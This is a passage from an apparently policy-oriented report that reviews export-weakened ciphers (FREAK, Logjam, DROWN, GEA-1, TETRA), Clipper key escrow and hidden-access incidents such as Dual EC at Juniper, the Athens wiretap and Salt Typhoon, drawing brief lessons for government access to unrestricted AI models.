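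Factoring each export key took 7 to 11 hours on rented Amazon computers and cost about $70 to $100, according to the researchers' bug report, reposted by Vulners. One of the keys belonged to the NSA's public website. Many servers kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored a key could use it for days or longer.

When the researchers scanned the internet, more than a quarter of HTTPS servers (those that offer encrypted web connections) still accepted export-grade RSA. Among popular sites the share was about 10%, according to Heninger's slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. A connection was vulnerable only if the browser also had the bug, but most mobile browsers did at the time.

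Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes the limits of the attack. The attacker must be between the victim and the server, which makes FREAK unattractive to ordinary cybercriminals but quite suitable for a state. The demonstration against the NSA's website let the researchers insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's own network.

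### Logjam: no bug needed

Two months later another team announced Logjam, which works against Diffie-Hellman, the other common way to agree on a temporary key. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a flaw in the TLS standard itself. The server signs the numbers it sends for the key exchange, but the signature does not cover which cipher it has chosen. A browser that had asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman could receive export-grade numbers with a valid signature and could not tell that an attacker had changed its request. Modern browsers never asked for export ciphers, but they accepted numbers as short as the export-grade ones.

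Diffie-Hellman uses a large prime number, which need not be secret, and most servers used one that came with their software. Two 512-bit primes accounted for 92% of the popular sites that still supported the export mode. The slow part of the attack depends only on the prime, so it had to be done only once for each. The team spent a week on each of the two primes, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. After that, breaking an individual connection took a median of 70 seconds.

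In early 2015, the attack threatened 8.4% of the million most popular sites with HTTPS, and 3.4% of all HTTPS servers whose certificates browsers trusted. Adrian and colleagues conclude that the designers of the export mode chose key sizes that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break, and that after two decades of better algorithms and computers, many others could break them too.

The paper also gives evidence that export rules were not the web's largest weakness. It estimated that a state had the resources to do the same preparation for a single 1,024-bit prime. The state could then read connections to about 18% of the most popular HTTPS sites without interfering in any handshake. No export rule required 1,024-bit primes. Engineers had chosen them because they thought them strong enough, and had then widely reused the same few.

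### DROWN: an old server exposes a new one

DROWN, published in March 2016, affected more servers than Logjam and worked even if the victim's browser refused weak encryption. The attack uses SSLv2, the 1995 version of the SSL protocol, which experts had long considered broken.

The attacker records about a thousand modern TLS connections, in each of which the browser has encrypted a secret with the server's RSA key. The attacker then sends altered copies of these encrypted secrets to a server that uses the same RSA key and still accepts SSLv2, an older protocol. The server's replies leak information about the secrets. In export mode, each reply is encrypted with only a 40-bit key, which the attacker can find by trying every key. After about 40,000 connections to this server, the attacker can work out the secret from one of the recorded connections and read its traffic.

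Aviram and colleagues carried this out in under eight hours on rented computers for $440. They had to test about 2^50 keys, roughly a thousand times the number of possible 40-bit keys, so each 40-bit search cost them about 43 cents.

They found that 33% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, as were 22% of those with trusted certificates. Only 17% of all HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2 themselves. The other vulnerable servers were exposed because their owners had used the same RSA key elsewhere, often on an email server that nobody had updated. Switching off the weak ciphers did not always help, because a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an attacker use export ciphers that the administrator had disabled.

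| Attack | Weak part | HTTPS servers affected | Popular sites affected | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 2015 | 512-bit RSA | over 25% accepted it | about 10% | $70 to $100 and 7 to 11 hours per server key |
| Logjam, 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman | 3.4% of those with trusted certificates | 8.4% | a week per shared prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| DROWN, 2016 | SSLv2 with a 40-bit cipher | 33% | 25% | $440 and under 8 hours to open one of 1,000 connections |

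These percentages measure how many servers were vulnerable, not how many people were attacked. The researchers showed what an attacker could do and warned software makers, who then removed or blocked the weak modes. An intelligence agency that had worked out the same methods earlier would have had good reason to keep them secret, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none.

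### Phone ciphers: A5/2 and GEA-1

GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, also had a deliberately weakened cipher for export. This cipher, A5/2, encrypted calls in countries to which European governments did not want to export the stronger A5/1. In 2003 the Israeli cryptographers Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller published an attack on A5/2 that could find the key from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation, in less than a second on a personal computer.

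This endangered A5/1 calls because GSM used the same session key for both ciphers. An attacker could record a call under A5/1, then use a fake base station to make the phone switch to A5/2 with the same key. Breaking A5/2 gave the attacker the key to the recorded call. Customers in countries with the stronger cipher were therefore at risk because their phones also supported the weaker one, which the phones needed to work abroad.

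GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection, followed the same pattern. Designers working for ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, created its first cipher, GEA-1, in 1998. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) quotes a design requirement that the cipher "should be generally exportable". GEA-1 had a 64-bit key, but its real strength was 40 bits.

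The cipher used three registers, which are rows of bits that it shifted and mixed at every step. Two of them together held 64 bits, so they should have had about 2^64 possible starting states. Because of how the cipher loaded the key, they had only 2^40. An attacker who could guess 65 bits of a message, for instance from the predictable headers of internet traffic, could recover the key with about as much work as trying every 40-bit key. To test whether this was an accident, the team generated a million random variants of the design, and none came close to being as weak.

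An ETSI spokesperson later told Motherboard that export rules had limited the strength of GEA-1, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*. These rules were European, not American. A French decree of 1998, for example, let people use and import encryption without authorisation if an attacker could break it in at most 2^40 trials.

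Anyone who read the specifications of a 40-bit export browser could see that its encryption was weak. Users of GEA-1 were misled, because the cipher was secret and its key was advertised as 64-bit. ETSI's own evaluators had called its protection against eavesdropping "adequate". Few websites used encryption of their own in the early 2000s, so an eavesdropper on a network that used GEA-1 could have read almost everything.

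By the time the paper came out, a survey of 100 operators had found none that used GEA-1 and 38 that gave priority to no encryption. ETSI had prohibited the cipher in new phones in 2013. Yet Beierle and colleagues tested six phones from 2016 to 2018, including two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, and all of them still supported it. This support allowed a downgrade attack like the one on A5/2. An attacker could record a session under the much stronger GEA-3 and later use a fake base station to make the phone reuse the old key with GEA-1. The industry's certification scheme did not offer a test to check that new phones had dropped the cipher until January 2021.

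GEA-2 followed about a year after GEA-1, once governments had eased the rules, and it shows no sign of deliberate weakening. The same team still broke it in about 2^45 steps, though the attacker had to know far more of the message than for GEA-1. Some ciphers from this period would therefore have become insecure even if they had not been weakened for export.

### TETRA radios

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armies, railways, airports and electricity companies use around the world. ETSI offers several ciphers for it, including TEA1 for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Meijer and Bokslag, 2023), a set of slides for a talk, labels TEA1 "readily exportable".

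ETSI kept the ciphers secret and gave them only to approved manufacturers under non-disclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, recovered three of them from an ordinary Motorola radio and found that TEA1 was deliberately weak. TEA1 takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before use, according to the vulnerability record in Vumetric's *Hacking police radios* (2023). At the rate in the table, this cuts the time needed to search all possible keys from 38 million years to about four seconds. Crypto Museum reports that the researchers broke the key on a real network in about a minute with an ordinary laptop.

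ETSI rejected the word "backdoor". It argued that export control rules determined the strength of its ciphers, as Critical Comms reports in *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*, and that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s. The researchers answered by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998. ETSI may well be right about why the cipher was weak, but that does not settle whether "backdoor" is the right word, because the people who build in a weakness required by a government rule can still hide it from the buyers.

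Some governments apparently knew the encryption was weak. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 about the sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran. The cable described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". The buyers who relied on TEA1 had no comparable source. Meijer and colleagues argue that the secrecy kept users and installers uninformed, while hostile states probably already had the specification.

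TETRA does not authenticate individual transmissions, so an intruder whom the network has accepted can also send false ones, which may be worse than eavesdropping. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter pointed out to an ETSI representative that TEA1 carries data for pipelines, railway signalling and the electric grid. Their operators cannot switch to TEA2 if they are not emergency services. The representative replied that some states could obtain TEA3, and that export controls constrain all three ciphers.

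Researchers have since found that TEA4, another cipher in the set for commercial users, also has a reduced key, like TEA1. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* puts its effective length at 56 bits, although hardly anyone seems to have adopted the cipher. ETSI introduced three replacements with 192-bit keys in 2022 and published them in 2024, so outsiders can now examine them.

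### Weak design or slow removal?

Export rules deserve only part of the blame for these failures. To judge how much, we can ask what would have happened if companies had removed every weak mode as soon as the rules allowed.

Removing export encryption from web software promptly in 2000 would have prevented FREAK and Logjam, which put users of strong encryption at risk fifteen years later. Both attacks depended on the old mode still being in place, though FREAK also required bugs in the browsers' encryption libraries, and Logjam a flaw in the TLS standard. Prompt removal would not have helped people abroad who had used 40-bit browsers in the 1990s, because the weak design itself had left them poorly protected.

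DROWN affected the largest share of popular sites, but export policy contributed least to it. SSLv2 had other serious flaws, and the reuse of RSA keys nearly doubled the number of vulnerable HTTPS servers. A faster version of the attack exploited further bugs in OpenSSL and worked against 26% of HTTPS servers. It took less than a minute on one processor core and needed no large key search. The general version did need one, and the 40-bit cipher made that search small enough to be practical. Aviram and colleagues therefore discuss the harm from obsolete encryption separately from the harm from deliberately weakened encryption.

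GEA-1, by contrast, did more harm through its weak design than through its slow removal. Its users in the early 2000s had 40-bit protection from the day they bought their phones, and no update could have helped them while the weakness remained secret. Slow removal added only the later danger to GEA-3 sessions. The harm from TEA1 came almost entirely from weak design. It fell on those who had bought TEA1 itself, and they kept it for so long partly because nobody had told them it needed replacing.

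The slow removal of weak ciphers was also predictable. Leaving an old cipher in place has no visible downside for a company, whereas removing it may cut off customers with old equipment. Aviram and colleagues observe that software makers usually drop compatibility only after somebody demonstrates a practical attack. In 1996 the cryptographers David Wagner and Bruce Schneier expected their attacks on SSLv2 to become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting the protocol, but about six million servers still accepted it twenty years later. When governments lifted the export rules, they permitted strong encryption but did not require anyone to remove weak encryption.

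In every case where the weak version endangered users of the strong one, the two versions shared something. FREAK and Logjam exploited a shared handshake, DROWN a shared RSA key, and the attacks on phones a shared session key. A separate product with its own keys, such as a TEA1 radio network, put only its own users at risk. How far this history applies to AI therefore depends heavily on whether an unrestricted model shares anything comparable with the public version.

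## How was key escrow meant to work, and why was it dropped?

Key escrow would have given everybody strong encryption, including the foreigners whom export rules limited to weak encryption, but the government would have held a copy of every key. The US government proposed it in 1993 and spent about five years trying to get industry to adopt it. As with unrestricted AI models, the state wanted a special power for itself, and the main danger was that something under guard, in this case a database of keys, would leak or be misused.

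### From an AT&T telephone to the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly planned an alternative, which became the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper by agreeing to buy many of the new boxes at more than $1,000 each. AT&T then recalled the DES version.

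The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, describes three options that officials saw. They could do nothing and lose many wiretaps, promote weak encryption and leave citizens poorly protected, or promote strong encryption with escrow. They chose escrow but made it voluntary. They hoped that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for encryption the police could not read, so the plan relied on criminals buying the same telephones as everyone else.

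In its announcement, *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the White House promised not to hide police access from the public. A buyer of a Clipper phone could have known about the spare key, whereas users of GEA-1 had no way to learn of its weakness. The White House did not rule out later restrictions on stronger products. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI had already argued for a ban on encryption that the police could not read.

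### The keys and the access field

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Its 80-bit key allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains that the cipher was secret because publishing it would have let anyone build a device that used it without escrow. A few outside experts with security clearances examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, though they had limited time. The NSA declassified the cipher in 1998.

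The two telephones agreed on a new "session key" at the start of each call. Each chip also held a permanent "unit key" of its own and a "family key" shared by every chip. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | tells the police which unit key to ask for |
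| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | opens the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | lets the receiving chip check that the field fits the call |

The chip encrypted the whole field with the family key before sending it. The chip at the other end decrypted the call only after receiving a field that passed its check.

No single agency was supposed to hold a complete unit key. The manufacturer made each key by combining two 80-bit components with exclusive-or, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It then gave one component to each of two "escrow agents", one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Someone with only one component would have learned nothing about the unit key, since all 2^80 possibilities would have remained.

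To listen to a suspect, the police would have gone through these steps:

1. They get a court order for a wiretap and record the encrypted call along with its access field.
2. They decrypt the field with the family key, which gives them the serial number and the encrypted session key.
3. They send both escrow agents a certificate that identifies the chip and the legal authority for the wiretap.
4. Each agent releases its component, and the police combine the two into the unit key.
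5. They use the unit key to recover the session key, and the session key to decrypt both sides of the conversation.

The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) set out the rules for step 3, which were looser than the White House's summary suggested. In a federal case, the investigating agency could write the certificate itself. The escrow agents had to release the components when they received the certificate, and a government lawyer would confirm it afterwards, "as soon thereafter as practicable". The agency had to give up its ability to decrypt when the surveillance ended. But if officials broke these procedures, the person under surveillance could not use the breach to keep the evidence out of court.

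Because a unit key never changed, anyone who kept it could decrypt every past and future call from that telephone. NIST acknowledged that the chip had no technical control against this, and that it did not enforce the split between the two agents. The factory loaded both components in one session, so the second agent could in principle have read the first one's component, and only office procedures prevented this. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

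### Blaze's false access fields

The NSA gave Blaze prototypes of a computer card for email and files, which contained a related chip, and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know how the chip forced users to send the access field. He published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* in 1994.

The receiving chip had the session key and the family key but not the sender's unit key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of passing. A cheating sender could try random strings on his own chip until it accepted one. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so a search took 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards working at once, it would have taken less than 45 seconds.

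An honest user's chip would accept the false field, and the two could communicate normally. If the police intercepted the message, they would find only a meaningless serial number and key. Cheating was even easier if both people took part, because they did not need to send a field at all. The receiver's chip could generate its own field and accept it.

Neither method helped anyone read another person's messages or weakened Skipjack. Blaze had defeated only the government's guaranteed access. The 42-minute search was also too slow for telephone calls, though acceptable for email or stored files. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* made both points in June 1994. It added that the designers had known users could defeat the access field, and that anyone determined to do so would choose something simpler, such as a second cipher on top of Clipper.

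NIST was right about the attack, but its answer weakened the case for escrow. If evasion was easy even without Blaze's method, escrow would catch only criminals who took no precautions. That might still have been most of them, and police routinely rely on such carelessness, but it was a much smaller benefit to weigh against the risk of keeping everyone's keys.

A longer checksum would have stopped the random search. With 64 bits, the average search on one card would have taken about 22 billion years. But the field had no spare room, so a longer checksum would probably have required redesigning the chips and the products around them. Blaze saw no comparable fix for two users who cheated together, short of restricting who could have the devices, which would have defeated the aim of selling them to the public. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung reported further attacks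 on Clipper and other escrow designs.

### The general case against escrow

Better engineering could fix a checksum. Critics of escrow also had objections that would apply to any design, however well made.

The National Research Council pointed out that key escrow systems were designed to be very strong against everyone except those with authorised access. It doubted the policy for reasons other than weak encryption, and recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States and that policy should follow the market more closely.

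Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, made the technical case against key escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They started from the police's demand for secret access to calls and stored files, anywhere in the world, at any hour and within two hours of a request. Any system that provides this needs one or more keys that stay secret for years but are available at short notice. These requirements conflict because every person and procedure that makes a key quicker to obtain also makes it easier to steal or misuse. Splitting the keys between agents, as Clipper did, makes theft harder but does not remove the conflict.

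Scale made the problem worse, because a worldwide system would have to deal with many products, companies and police forces. Abelson and colleagues judged that building it securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field" and expected the system to cost many billions of dollars. Some proposals would also have stored the keys that people use to sign contracts and payments. Anyone with a copy of such a key can forge its owner's signature, so the owner can plausibly deny a genuine one. The police didn't need signing keys, but these were hard to leave out because some keys were used for both signing and encryption.

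The same eleven people and four others returned to the subject in 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*. By then many services created a new key for each conversation and deleted it afterwards, so that someone who later broke in could not read old messages. Exceptional access would have forced these services to keep a way to unlock those messages. *Keys Under Doormats* also asked what a company should do when other governments demanded the same access. A company that had built a way in for the American police could no longer tell China that none existed.

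These are predictions about systems that nobody had built at that scale. They apply most strongly to plans like those of the 1990s, which covered every call and file, because a narrower system would need fewer keys and fewer people to handle them.

### The case for exceptional access

Courts have long issued orders letting the police listen to a suspect's calls, and encryption can make those orders worthless. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when the government announced Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that criminals and terrorists now misuse strong encryption as the NSA had predicted, and that societies are only beginning to feel the consequences. On this view, escrow could be justified even if it is proven to add a weakness, because governments routinely accept some risk in return for other benefits, and cryptographers have no special authority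 to decide how much risk is worth taking to solve a murder.

Later defenders of government access asked for less than Clipper's designers had. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published six principles for exceptional access. They accepted that the police could not expect to gain access every time, and that access should be targeted, be open to public scrutiny and not threaten the trust between a company and its users. Their best-known suggestion was that a messaging company could silently add an official to a suspect's chat. This needs no store of keys, but it requires the company to hide from its users who is in the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the principle about trust.

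In 2019, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, narrowed the question further. The group, which included former officials and cryptographers, set aside messages in transit and concentrated on phones that the police had already seized under a warrant. An official who needs the phone in hand can't search millions of people at once, and a thief with a stolen key would need the phone too. The group did not endorse a particular design, but it thought access to seized phones was worth studying. This is probably the most defensible form of exceptional access.

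Defenders of key escrow can also point out that many companies keep copies of their employees' keys so that they can open files when somebody leaves or forgets a password. This shows that an organisation can store keys usefully, but Abelson and colleagues explained why a company's task is easier. A company recovers keys for stored files, usually in the same office and with the employee's knowledge, and it decides when to destroy the keys. It has almost no reason to recover the key to a telephone call, because if a key fails the two callers can make a new one. The police wanted secret access through outsiders, which the companies' own systems did not provide.

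It is less clear how much access the police were losing. In 2011 Blaze cited the latest official count of American wiretaps, in which investigators had encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and it had never kept them from the evidence. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, later said that the bureau had not had much trouble with encryption in the 1990s either. This evidence weakens the case for Clipper more than the case for access today. It describes the years before phones were encrypted by default in 2014, and the count would miss any case in which officials did not request a wiretap because they expected encryption to make it useless.

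### Why the policy ended

People disagree about why escrow failed partly because they treat the Clipper chip and the escrow policy as one thing. After Clipper, the government tried again in July 1996, proposing that private companies hold the keys and renaming the idea "key recovery". That October, Vice President Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into future products. They had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licences. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to around late 1997, although the link between exports and key recovery lasted into 1998.

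Blaze's discovery can't explain the end of the wider policy, which outlived his paper by more than three years. Kehl and colleagues call the discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper, but even that is doubtful, since AT&T's product encrypted telephone calls and searching for a false field took too long for those. A front-page story in the New York Times surely damaged Clipper's reputation, though Blaze himself says only that he may have hastened its end. He puts more weight on cost, because Clipper required special hardware at a time when software was making encryption almost free.

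Jarvis and Martin argue that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was the decisive factor. They interviewed eleven people from government, business and the civil-liberties movement in early 2021. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning also thought industry had perhaps mattered most. Microsoft led much of the lobbying. The lobbyists argued that foreign customers would buy their encryption elsewhere if Washington held the keys.

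Baker complained that "nobody looked too closely" at this claim. He thought a company could have left the keys for its Turkish customers in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts. That might have reassured some buyers, but it would have required many governments to agree on a system, and they were moving away from one. France supported the American plan, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected it. These refusals made industry's forecast of lost sales believable, so foreign refusal and lost sales are hard to separate as explanations.

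Civil-liberties groups had opposed escrow from the start. When NIST asked for comments on the Clipper standard, nearly all of the 298 replies from industry and individuals were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the replies are better evidence of a well-organised campaign than of public opinion. In 1996, in Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the export rules, a federal judge in California ruled that the Constitution protects an encryption program's source code as speech.

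Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thinks such rulings and public anger about privacy brought the policy "to its knees", and saw little influence from industry. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, remembers that the papers his committee sent to the president never raised the court cases as relevant to escrow. Baker thinks the privacy groups would have lost alone but were formidable together with Silicon Valley. The groups were not fully independent of industry, because Microsoft supported some of them.

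The interviews have limits, since only about a fifth of the 55 people whom Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk, those who did were recalling events from more than twenty years before, and some had reputations to protect. But the outcome of the dispute supports the commercial explanation, because the government met industry's demand, which was the hardest to resist. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) found that the later, looser rules seemed to satisfy industry, while privacy groups were still worried about surveillance.

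If officials gave up escrow mainly because it threatened exports, its defeat is poor evidence that it was unsafe. Concern about exports would probably be weaker for an unrestricted AI model made for a single agency, because the vendor's foreign customers would not have to buy it.

### What nobody tested

By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its encrypting telephones, and only some contained the Clipper chip. The model that used only Clipper went mainly to the US government. No other company brought a full product with the chip to market. The key database therefore never held millions of citizens' keys or drew requests from police forces across the country, so it never became the target that critics had warned about. No one learned whether two agencies could guard such a database for decades, how often officials would break the rules, or whether criminals would buy the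 telephones.

Abelson and colleagues thought this uncertainty counted against escrow. In the 1998 edition of their paper, which Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems* quotes, they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build it. That is reasonable for a system that would cover everyone, since a failure would be hard to undo, but it does not show how likely a leak was. Better evidence of that risk comes from the hidden access and secret tools that governments did build and use.

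## What happened when hidden access and secret tools got out?

The NSA uses the name NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that it believes only it can exploit. *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) examines the American strategy of attacking communications with methods that no other country could use. This was easier in the Second World War, when the Germans relied on the Enigma cipher machine and American forces on a different one, SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without endangering their own messages. Today both sides use the same phones and firewalls, so an agency that keeps a weakness in them secret must trust that nobody else will find it, steal it or take it over. Buchanan thought this trust depended on American advantages that were already "under serious threat".

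### Dual EC: a secret number

Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. A program called a generator produces them by stretching a small secret value, called its state, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), and NIST published it as a standard in 2006.

Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself *s* times gives *s*P. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *s*P when *s* is large. When the generator's state is *s*, it outputs most of the x-coordinate of *s*Q and uses the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next state.

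The danger lies in how somebody chose the two points. Suppose the person who chose them knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can predict the generator:

1. They observe one output, which contains 30 of the 32 bytes of the x-coordinate of *s*Q.
2. They try all 65,536 (2^16) values of the two missing bytes, and so obtain a short list of candidates for the point *s*Q.
3. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.
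4. The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state, from which they can compute everything the generator will produce.

Without *d*, an attacker would have to solve the mathematical problem that protects elliptic-curve encryption in general. That would have kept everybody else out as long as *d* stayed secret.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, presented this attack in 2007. They proved a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone held *d*. NIST kept the standard for six more years. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on Snowden's documents, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness deliberately, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. There is still no public evidence that an outsider obtained the *d* for the standard's own points, and the best-documented failure involved a company that had chosen a different Q.

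### Juniper: an intruder changes the lock

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which connect offices through encrypted links called virtual private networks (VPNs). In October 2008 it added Dual EC, with its own Q, to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. Juniper later assured customers that ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden that output from an attacker.

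Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered the software for *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) and found that the second generator never ran in the normal configuration, because another routine had already set its loop counter to the final value. A laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use had missed this. The 2008 release also lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least about 26 bytes. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter account by the same team, says they knew of no security benefit from going beyond 20. Juniper has not explained these changes or how it chose its Q, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone knew the matching *d*.

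In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. The edit changed little more than two constants, part of Q and the expected answer to a self-test. Juniper distributed the altered code in its official releases for more than three years. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change. In October 2013 Juniper assured customers that it used its own Q, but it was shipping the intruder's. Juniper found the unauthorised code in a review in December 2015. Its first repair only restored the old Q, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

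The researchers confirmed the danger by putting their own Q into a firewall they had bought. They could then decrypt a VPN connection using only a recording of it. Nobody has published a list of victims, and passive eavesdropping leaves no trace. The US government used these firewalls, so it may have been one. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to adopt Dual EC and that hackers linked to China had changed Q in 2012.

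The intruder at Juniper only had to replace a constant, not steal the key that debates about exceptional access usually focus on guarding. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* points out that in a product without a mechanism for such access, an attacker would normally have to make "extremely invasive changes" that somebody might notice. For AI, the closest equivalent is a setting that relaxes the filters on a shared service (step 3), because an intruder who controlled the setting could use it without copying any model.

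### Athens: a dormant wiretap

Telephone exchanges often contain software for lawful interception, which copies a suspect's calls to the police. Vodafone Greece's exchanges, made by the Swedish company Ericsson, had basic parts of this software installed. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), Vodafone would have had to pay millions of dollars for further equipment and passwords to use it. Both companies said Vodafone had not bought these, so officially nobody in Greece could use the software.

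Intruders switched on Ericsson's software anyway and hid that it was running, using about 6,500 lines of their own code written in a specialist language for these exchanges. According to The Nation's *An Olympian Scandal*, they recorded the calls of the prime minister, his wife, the foreign and defence ministers and 100 other subscribers, from before the Athens Olympics of August 2004 until March 2005.

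Ericsson discovered the rogue software by accident, after Vodafone asked it to find out why some text messages had failed to arrive. According to The Register (2007), Vodafone then removed the software instead of watching who used it, erased important logs and destroyed the visitors' book at one exchange. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million. The government kept the affair secret for nearly a year. A Vodafone network manager died the day after the discovery, and people still dispute whether the two were connected.

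Prevelakis and Spinellis, who reconstructed the break-in for the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2007, could not say who was responsible, or whether the intruders were outsiders or had help from an employee. In *A Death in Athens*, a conference talk about his investigation for The Intercept, the journalist James Bamford (2015) claimed that the NSA and CIA had secretly worked with the Greek government to tap phones during the Olympics. He said the agencies had promised to remove the spyware afterwards but instead used it against Greek officials and journalists. The Intercept (2015) published documents from Snowden's archive in which the NSA described an active role in every Olympics since 1984. These documents make Bamford's claim plausible but don't prove it.

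If Bamford is right, a partner that was given access for one purpose kept it for another, so better protection against theft would not have helped the Greek ministers. It also would not stop an agency from using an unrestricted model in a way its supplier never agreed to.

### Salt Typhoon: inside the carriers

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required American telephone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. The group broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

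The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. Their targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. The hackers also took a list from Verizon and AT&T of people under US surveillance, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima's *How Chinese Hackers Graduated From Clumsy Corporate Thieves to Military Weapons*. CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security* explains that such a list is valuable because China would know which of its agents the Americans had detected if it could read the intelligence orders sent to carriers.

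The hackers went unnoticed for years. The FBI now says the wider campaign began by 2019, but The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reports that officials began investigating only in the late spring of 2024.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from the wiretap systems. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) states that the hackers breached these systems at several carriers, but the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted in January 2025 that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or which systems they had targeted. Some of the flaws they exploited dated from 2018 and had patches that many companies had never installed. Poor maintenance therefore explains at least part of how they got in,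 and anyone with that much access to a carrier's network could probably have stolen call records without the 1994 law. The law mattered once the hackers were inside, because they found a record of whom the government was watching and systems designed to pick out particular people's calls.

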